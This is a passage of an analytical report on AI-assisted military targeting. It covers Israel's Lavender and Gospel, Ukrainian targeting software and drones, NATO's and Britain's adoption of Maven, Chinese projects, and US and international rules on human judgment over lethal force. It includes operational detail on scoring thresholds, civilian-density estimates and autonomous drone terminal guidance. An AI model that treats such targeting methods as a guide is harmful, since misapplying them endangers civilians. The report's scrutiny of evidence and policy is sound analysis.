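All claims about Lavender's error rate come from anonymous officers. They told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged about 90% of the selections correct. They said the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind each name. Four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people. If 10% of those were mistakes, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

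The main weakness of the error rate is that the officers' accounts differ on what counted as correct. They describe it as affiliation with Hamas in one passage and membership of its military wing in another. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, and a ministry clerk is normally a civilian under the law of armed conflict. If the checkers counted clerks as correct answers, more than 10% of the people on the list could have been unlawful targets. The sample size is a smaller problem, because a random sample of 300 would fix the error rate to within three or four percentage points.

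The sample also tested the system only at the threshold in use at the time. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short, and that 37,000 was the peak. The error rate was probably higher on those days. Even when the system named a militant correctly, the army could attack the wrong person. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home.

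B., an officer, reported spending about 20 seconds on each junior target and checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's. B. claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male nurse or a militant's brother.

The Washington Post's sources describe more varied practice. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours, and at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Both newsrooms may be right, since practice probably differed between units and between junior and senior targets. But the 20-second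 figure comes from one officer and shouldn't be applied to every Israeli strike.

The dates are also uncertain. One of the six officers told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while others said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. These accounts are hard to reconcile, although people can easily misremember wartime dates by a week or two.

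Some officers defended the method. One argued that investigating every junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, and B. trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s argument has some merit, because angry people make bad decisions about whom to kill. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts doing the same job, which is needed to judge whether Lavender did better.

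Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. *The New York Times* later reported that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* says the newspaper's reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials. The limit of about 20 is therefore better supported than the claims about error rates or review time.

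People set these limits, and an army without AI could have set the same ones. For comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against ISIS, said the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero. If the officers are right, Lavender supplied enough junior targets for the army to apply its limit thousands of times.

Software also helped estimate how many civilians were in a building. A soldier told The Washington Post that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that count by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the screen showed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb. For example, if 900 phones were still connecting in a district of 4,000 residents, the result would be 22.5%, and a building there would show green even if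 60 people were sheltering in it. The method could also undercount people, because young children rarely have phones and many adults in Gaza had no electricity to charge theirs.

Documents give some support to this account. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

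### The army's denials and its own account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of these claims. In a reply to the *Guardian*, which had early access to the Lavender testimony, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people soldiers may attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

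In a longer statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, the army sets out the procedure it says its staff must follow. The Gospel flags an object for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst checks the sources behind the recommendation, looks for other relevant information and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. A separate operational commander decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm. The rules forbid analysts to identify anyone as a target solely because the person appears in Lavender.

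These rules would catch many of the errors that the officers describe. But the army's denial that it has a predictive system conflicts with what its own officers have said in public. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said that the unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology. So a system that scored people almost certainly existed, whatever its name, but the claims about how carelessly soldiers used it still depend on anonymous testimony.

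The dispute over the Gospel is partly about what "target" means. In November 2023 the army said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", while the later statement says it can't generate targets on its own. These could both be true if "target" means a suggestion in the first statement and an approved target in the second.

The procedure also depends on each person in the chain making an independent check. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who doesn't know the source may treat an analyst's agreement with Lavender as separate evidence.

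Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, could settle much of the argument. But the army had not allowed outsiders to examine the systems when Sylvia (2025) assessed them, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the Lavender testimony. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where soldiers used the tools. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree on several points, so the officers probably didn't make up the practice, but their accounts can't show how common it was.

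### Ukraine's battlefield software and drones

Much of Ukraine's software does a simpler job than Lavender. When a drone crew spots a Russian howitzer in a line of trees, for example, it marks the position on Delta, the armed forces' shared digital map, which also shows reports from other units, satellites and sensors. Staff elsewhere can compare the mark with live drone video. A program such as GIS Arta then offers the target to a gun crew that is in range and free, and the gunners can calculate their aim on a tablet with the Kropyva app. The drone stays overhead so they can correct the next shot. *The Times* reported in May 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time needed to arrange a strike from 20 minutes to one.

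None of these steps requires machine learning, since finding a gun within range is mostly geometry. AI is used to search the video. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers platform detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though that count can include false alarms and repeated detections of the same tank. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that the company is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but this is a supplier's claim, and Ukraine's own programs clearly do much of the work.

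Small attack drones are closer to autonomous weapons. A pilot normally steers one by video link, which Russian jamming often cuts in the last few hundred metres. Many drones now let the pilot select a vehicle while the link still works, and software then follows the vehicle and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

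In that arrangement a person still chooses the target. If the software also chooses the target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The hardware may be almost the same, so a software update or a changed setting could be enough to make the drone autonomous. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its drones could recognise 64 types of military object. Saker also said the drones had already made some attacks without human oversight, but the evidence for those attacks is the company's own statement.

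Even a pilot who has chosen the target cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming and keep the pilot in control, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), published by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. DefenseScoop reported that NATO listed targeting among the intended uses, along with combining intelligence and planning.

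In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs large NATO exercises from Norway, trained selected staff so that it could include the Maven Smart System in those exercises. The system received full approval on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it can now run on classified networks and that NATO may use it for missions as well as exercises. By July NATO was using it to watch Russian forces near its eastern flank, according to RBC-Ukraine's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* (2026), which cites *The Times*. These sources do not establish that NATO has used the system to choose a target for a real strike.

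Less is public about the limits that individual members place on the alliance's software. NATO has its own principles for responsible use of AI, but most of the weapons belong to member states, which can attach conditions when they lend forces to an operation. A target that the software nominates may therefore go to a crew working under stricter national rules.

So far, countries differ most clearly on whether to buy Maven at all. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed its own contract in November 2026. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Germany's armed forces do without Maven, even though Palantir says that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's version. That assurance doesn't cover updates and repairs, for which a system that changes every few months also needs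 its supplier. France has built an alternative. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes Berthier, a French army language model for staff officers.

In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning, decisions and targeting, using tools already tested in Ukraine. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two sides said they would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. The announcement mainly covered investment and jobs, with little about who would check a machine's recommendation before a British strike. Britain is also building a "digital targeting web", a network meant to link its sensors and weapons by 2027.

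### China

China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants similar systems, but the public evidence consists mostly of procurement records and essays. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. Drones and other autonomous vehicles were the largest group. Buyers also wanted software to analyse intelligence, recognise targets and support commanders. The contracts are good evidence of what the buyers wanted, but the products may have arrived late or failed their tests.

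Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which the side that understands the battlefield and decides faster has the advantage. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China describes a related PLA concept, multi-domain precision warfare, which would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of forces and strike them. This task is broader than Maven's usual one of finding a launcher, because the software would also have to work out which radar or supply depot the rest of the force depends on.

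Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job the team said would take human planners 48 hours. These were simulations, and the speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles and found Chinese experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust.

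The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there are no wartime users to interview and no strikes to investigate. Some of this software is probably in service, but outsiders don't know how well it finds targets or how much Chinese officers check a target before approving it.

### The systems compared

| System | Function | Type of target | Stated human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
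| The Gospel (Israel) | Suggests places to investigate or attack | Buildings, tunnels, equipment | Analyst and intelligence officer approve the target; commander approves the strike | Army confirms it exists; details of use mostly anonymous |
| Lavender (Israel) | Scores people, or, by the army's account, cross-references intelligence | Suspected militants | Same as for the Gospel | Scoring tool supported by an officer's public talk; error rate and review times anonymous |
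| Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva (Ukraine) | Share sightings and link them to guns | Mostly vehicles, guns and troops | People choose targets and fire | Widely documented use; few independent performance figures |
| Drones with onboard recognition (Ukraine) | Follow a chosen target, or in some cases search for one | Mostly vehicles and troops | Pilot normally selects the target | Good for guidance after selection; company claims for fully autonomous attacks |
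| Maven Smart System NATO | Combines intelligence, supports planning and targeting | Military targets generally | Supports commanders' decisions | Official statements on purchase and approval; little on strikes |
| Palantir partnership (UK) | Planning, decisions and targeting | Not specified | Supports commanders' decisions | Government announcement |
| Decision-support projects (China) | Analyse intelligence, recognise targets, compare plans | Forces and the networks that connect them | Commander decides | Contracts, research papers and military writing; almost nothing on fielded use |

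## What the written principles require

Most texts on how people should control military AI are policies that a government can rewrite or pledges that it can drop, rather than laws. The most detailed is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from the 2012 version, and neither version defines it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities.

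There is a reasonable case for leaving the word "appropriate" open. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot, while an officer planning to bomb a house often has hours. Any fixed standard that the gun could meet would be too lax for the officer. But an open standard sets no minimum, so nobody can show that an officer failed to meet it in a particular strike.

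The rule also concerns design, so a system can satisfy it by letting an officer exercise judgment, whether or not the officer does so in a particular case. Separate provisions require people to use these weapons with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators have the right training. People often summarise these requirements as keeping a human "in the loop", as a defence official did in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not use that phrase, and it allows weapons to select and engage targets without further human approval.

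The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A former official from the same office recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had mistakenly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

The directive adds testing and, for some weapons, an extra review. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask them for further input. Later software changes require new tests to check that critical safety features still work. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and know how to switch functions on and off.

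The directive defines "failure" broadly to include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and enemy decoys, so an operator accepting a wrong label counts as a failure that developers should design against. However, they only have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive gives no figure for that either.

The extra review applies to autonomous weapons and takes place twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and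 the three look for evidence that the controls, training and safeguards work. They also need a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in use. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires another review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the review. Nor do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, or systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't extend to the rules on testing and human judgment. (In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review.)

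The directive binds the whole Defense Department, but only as internal policy, which is why some members of Congress want to write parts of it into law. It doesn't cover cyber operations or mines. As Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it also doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### The five AI principles of 2020

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI. They are much shorter than the directive, but they also cover AI that isn't part of a weapon, including Maven.

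The "responsible" principle requires staff to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The "equitable" principle requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, if most of a launcher detector's training images come from deserts, it will make more mistakes in farmland, and the people living there will bear the risk.

"Reliable" AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. This rule is demanding for Maven, which was first used to alert intelligence analysts and later for targeting. A detector accurate enough to direct an analyst's attention may not be accurate enough to put a truck on a target list, so tests for the first use don't show that it is reliable for the second.

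"Governable" AI lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The 18th Airborne Corps followed this principle when its operators turned off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. AI is "traceable" if the relevant staff understand it well enough and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

The principles contain no numbers and don't name an official who must decide whether a system complies. Their scope became less clear in May 2021, when the deputy defense secretary wrote that they apply to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term the Pentagon had not defined anywhere, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2022 the department published a plan for putting the principles into practice. It was also preparing a general AI policy with detailed instructions, which would have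 been a natural place for rules on software like Maven, but the DoD Inspector General found in November 2024 that the policy and instructions were overdue.

### Pledges between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and its measures are worded as what states "should" do. Several resemble the Pentagon's principles, including auditable methods, well-defined uses, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

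The declaration's most useful measure for targeting software is that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand its limits. They should understand them well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies to an officer who approves Maven's recommendations. But there are no inspections, and endorsing states judge their own compliance.

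NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list clearly overlaps with the Pentagon's, but it adds an explicit reference to international humanitarian law and human rights law. Its wording on responsibility is also firmer, requiring "clear human responsibility" for AI applications. The principles are a political commitment by the allies and cover decision-support software as well as weapons. In 2022 NATO created a review board to help put them into practice, but the board doesn't police how a member state uses its own weapons.

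The broadest pledges have come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, under which states should maintain appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text with 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

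It would be easy to conclude that support fell because the texts became more specific. That may be part of the reason, but the US government also changed between the second and third summits, and the new one has been generally sceptical of international AI agreements. None of the three texts is binding. (UN talks on autonomous weapons, which could lead to binding rules, run separately.)

Many campaigners and governments prefer the term "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious, and proposes "mindful" instead, to stress deliberate and conscious judgment. This emphasis is better, but none of the three adjectives specifies what an officer must do before approving, such as which images to look at and how long to spend on them.

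### Does the directive reach Maven?

The Pentagon's most detailed rules cover weapons, and Maven may not count as a weapon. The 2023 directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) does not list this exclusion, so the 2023 revision made the gap in coverage explicit just as the army was turning Maven into a targeting tool.

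Much therefore depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition, which is roughly one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. Maven is arguably "related equipment" for an artillery battery that receives its targets from it. But the battery could fire without Maven, and the platform also serves bombers, planners and supply clerks, which suggests that it is not part of a weapon system. This second reading seems more natural for the platform as a whole, but it is less convincing for the parts most directly involved in firing.

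The directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons comes close to describing Maven. It lists functions such as identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritising the ones selected, but only as functions of a weapon system. A model that recognises launchers would clearly fall under the directive if it were built into a missile, but probably not if it ran on a server.

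The table applies the directive's wording to Maven's main functions. The answers are interpretations, since the text doesn't mention Maven.

| Function | Closest wording in the directive | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking launchers in satellite images | Identifying potential targets | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system |
| Merging reports on one map | None | Probably not |
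| Summarising intelligence with a language model | None | Probably not |
| Ranking approved targets | Prioritising selected targets | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system |
| Recommending an aircraft or a battery | None that fits exactly | Arguable, since the output is a choice of weapon |
| Connecting sensor to weapon after a person approves the target | Engaging a target that an operator selected | Probably, as a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review |
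| Doing the same with no approval (not a reported use of Maven) | Selecting and engaging targets without further intervention | Yes, as an autonomous weapon that normally needs senior review |

The last two rows differ only in whether a person selected the target, and the directive is not very clear about what selecting involves. It defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". If Maven nominates the truck in the orchard and an officer clicks "approve", the usual reading would be that the officer selected it, because nobody could attack it before the click. One could also argue that the software identified the truck and the officer merely let the process continue. The directive sets no minimum for how much the officer must do, so on the usual reading one click after two seconds counts as selection.

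The wording is firmer about groups. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but a general type of tank doesn't count as a specific target group. With Maven, an officer could therefore approve a column of 12 launchers on a road in one go. But if the officer gave a standing order to strike every launcher the model finds, and the system carried it out without further approval, the software would be selecting the targets and the arrangement would be an autonomous weapon. Commanders can still tell staff in advance which types of target matter most, as the 18th Airborne Corps does, as long as a person then approves each actual target or group.

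If the directive covered today's Maven, it wouldn't trigger the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but its rules on realistic testing, understandable controls and certified operators would apply. The clearest difference would be in training. According to Probasco, the services had no formal training for Maven as late as March 2026, and the directive would have required them to certify that every operator had received it.

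### The 2026 argument over definitions

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which made these questions of wording a public argument. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the software running the kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. They write that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone, although the decision about what to strike is moving into the software that commands the drones. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

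Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, and they see the wider definition as part of doing that properly. Their argument also fits the directive, which already defines autonomy by what a system does. It therefore makes little sense for whether a system counts as autonomous to depend on whether the code runs in the drone or somewhere else.

Under Bondar and Mande's definition, Maven would still not be an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each target, because the platform doesn't select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition would apply only if someone removed the approval step. Elsewhere they describe the scope more broadly, as any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include Maven today, but it might also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, because a bomber can't attack without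 fuel.

Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that people use the existing terms to mean different things and that the Pentagon should update its definitions without starting again. CSIS had also advised against a broad rewrite before the 2023 revision. Part of the difficulty is that many existing weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's definitions depending on the mode they are in, as the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out. Targeting software would also fit more than one definition if an administrator could switch off an approval step in the settings.

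The Pentagon could more simply keep the definition of an autonomous weapon and extend the directive's rules on testing, controls and training to any software that nominates targets or recommends weapons. It could keep the senior review for systems that attack without approval. This would avoid the argument over whether mapping software counts as a weapon. It would also add work for a programme that changes its software every few months, which is presumably one reason the Pentagon might resist it.

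### Where US policy stands in December 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. One of the projects he ordered, Agent Network, is meant to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. The memo discusses "responsible AI", but mainly to reject suppliers' limits on lawful military use and ideological adjustments to models. It sets no standard for human judgment over the use of force.

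To remove obstacles to AI, Hegseth also gave officials the power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are department policy, not statute. It is unclear whether the new power could override the directive, which has its own waiver procedure.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Both accounts are second-hand, so their exact wording matters less than the general change they describe. If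 they are right, the doctrine treats human initiation as present practice that may change.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it.

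The nearest substitute is the memorandum's definition of controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets while an operator watches could meet that definition, even if the operator approves none of the strikes and can only stop the next one. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, unlawful surveillance and the rights of Americans, not mistaken strikes abroad.

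Trump also rescinded a national security memorandum that Joe Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. This restriction was one of the few American rules written directly for targeting software used only to advise. The order gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, which could include a replacement, and called for a classified annex.

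Reactions to the June memorandum differed sharply. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought it could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC accused the administration of removing guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Rocco welcomed the plan to update military AI policy (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

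No revised directive had become public by early December, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version, and its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment." The June memorandum does not require Hegseth to keep or change that standard.

The 2020 principles also appear to be in force. The 2023 directive incorporates them, and the June memorandum doesn't mention them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which Congress's watchdog measured Pentagon projects against the department's own AI guidelines and found that the projects didn't always follow them closely. This suggests the guidelines were still in effect. But the memorandum orders agencies to bring all their AI policies into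 line with its priorities, so the principles could change without much notice. The "equitable" principle seems the most likely to change, given how Hegseth writes about bias.

The office that looks after the principles has also lost some independence. It reported directly to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Under the directive, the office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. Since Feinberg's order of March 2026 it has also been responsible for Maven, so it both promotes the platform and advises on how to test AI.

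### Traceability and one Maven recommendation

The traceability principle is a general commitment that falls far short of a working rule. Read literally, it requires staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, along with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The Pentagon could meet those requirements with good manuals and a description of the training data, without recording why an officer approved a particular strike.

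Anyone investigating a mistake needs more than that. Suppose Maven recommends attacking the truck in the orchard, an officer approves, and two weeks later it turns out the truck was carrying irrigation pipes. A record that let investigators reconstruct the decision would look something like this invented example.

| Item | Example entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Satellite image at 09:10; radio signal at 09:25 from within a 300-metre oval; drone video at 09:38 | Whether the reports were recent, independent and about the same vehicle |
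| Model version | Launcher detector 14.2, released on 3 June | Whether other recommendations came from the same faulty model |
| Confidence | Score of 0.87; display threshold of 0.60; 41% of boxes with similar scores were correct in farmland tests | How much the detection was really worth |
| Reviewer | Analyst accepted the detection at 09:40 after 50 seconds of video; targeting officer approved the target at 09:44 | Who looked at what, and for how long |
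| Reason for approval | "Launch rails visible in video; radar traced rocket fire to this orchard at 08:52; nobody in the yard" | Whether anyone had evidence beyond the label |

The data sources have to be the original reports and their times, because a merged result would hide, for example, that the satellite image showed a lorry while the radio signal came from the next field.

Recording the model version lets staff use one known error to find others like it. If developers learn that version 14.2 confuses pipes with launch rails, staff can find every other target that version nominated and recheck those not yet attacked. Without the version number, they would have to recheck every target, which they probably wouldn't do during a fast campaign.

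The confidence score measures only resemblance, so an officer who sees "0.87" and nothing else will very likely overestimate the evidence. In this example, when testers tried the model on farmland, fewer than half of the boxes with similar scores contained real launchers. The record should therefore include the test result from similar terrain, and the officer should see it before approving the strike.

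Software can fill in most of these items, but a person has to write the reason. If that takes two minutes per target, then at the pace of the 2026 Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, it takes about 11 hours of staff time a day across the whole force. That is little time for a campaign of that size, but two minutes can matter a great deal when a single launcher is about to fire. The officer could then record the reason aloud, or add it right after the strike and mark it as written later.

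The greater risk is that the reasons become a formality. If "confirmed launcher" is at the top of a menu, tired officers will choose it every time, and the record will just repeat the detector's label. Asking them for one fact that didn't come from the detector would make this harder. Staff should also keep a record of the recommendations they reject. If an analyst accepted 400 detections, knowing whether they rejected another 300 or none helps show how careful they were.

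How much of this Maven already records is not public. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those records would cover the first three rows of the table fairly well, but a log of the software's logic need not include the officer's reasoning.

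Language models require a longer record. If one summarised the intelligence on the orchard, investigators would need to know which version of the model was used, the exact question the officer asked and the documents the model drew on. They would also need the summary itself, because asking the same question again could produce a different answer.

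## The case that existing law and command responsibility are enough

Pentagon leaders, Palantir and many military lawyers think software like Maven needs no new treaty and few detailed rules of its own. They generally argue that the law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever tools they use, and that a named person approves each strike. They also say that software that combines more data faster should make fewer mistakes than tired analysts, and that it leaves a digital record investigators can check. In their view, extra procedure causes delay, which can kill an army's own soldiers and help rivals who will not wait, and detailed rules would soon be out of date.

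Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the fullest official version of this case in *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces’ Third International Conference* (2019), which cites Project Maven as an example. Measurement can't settle the parts of the case that concern what the law means or what an army owes to whom, but each step also relies on a factual claim that evidence could support or undermine.

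| Step | Legal or moral premise | Empirical premise | Evidence that bears on the empirical premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law covers any tool | Duties belong to people, whatever they use | Armies know what those duties require of software users | National legal guidance, legal reviews |
| A named person approves | Whoever approves a strike answers for it | That person really checks the target | Experiments on automation bias, review times in Gaza and Iran |
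| Better data, fewer mistakes | Protecting civilians matters more than manual control | Teams with AI make fewer errors, and don't cancel the gain by striking more | Accuracy tests, investigations of civilian deaths |
| Decisions leave a record | Armies should be able to explain their strikes | The record is useful and somebody reads it | Inquiries after mistaken strikes |
| Delay costs soldiers' lives | Commanders may give weight to their own troops' safety | Extra checks cause delays that kill | How many strikes are truly urgent |
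| Rivals will not wait | A state may accept some risk of error to avoid defeat | Rivals gain a real advantage by checking less | Performance of rival systems in war |
| Detailed rules age quickly | Broad duties protect people well enough | Officials can't write specific rules that last | How long existing rules have stayed useful |

### A law that is neutral between technologies

Ney argued that lawyers facing a new technology mostly need to explain how existing principles apply to it and rarely need to fill a gap in the law. He considered "human control" useful as a means of protecting civilians, but not an end in itself. If a self-guiding weapon would hit a launcher and spare a nearby farmhouse, while a hand-aimed shell would hit both, insisting on the shell would defeat the purpose of the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related point that distinction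 mainly regulates how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves.

Few governments dispute the premise that international law applies to military AI. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution affirming that it applies throughout the technology's life cycle, while two voted against and five abstained (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*). Critics of military AI often agree. In *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, Batt wants much stronger protection than AI companies offer, but writes that a war crime committed using AI is a war crime.

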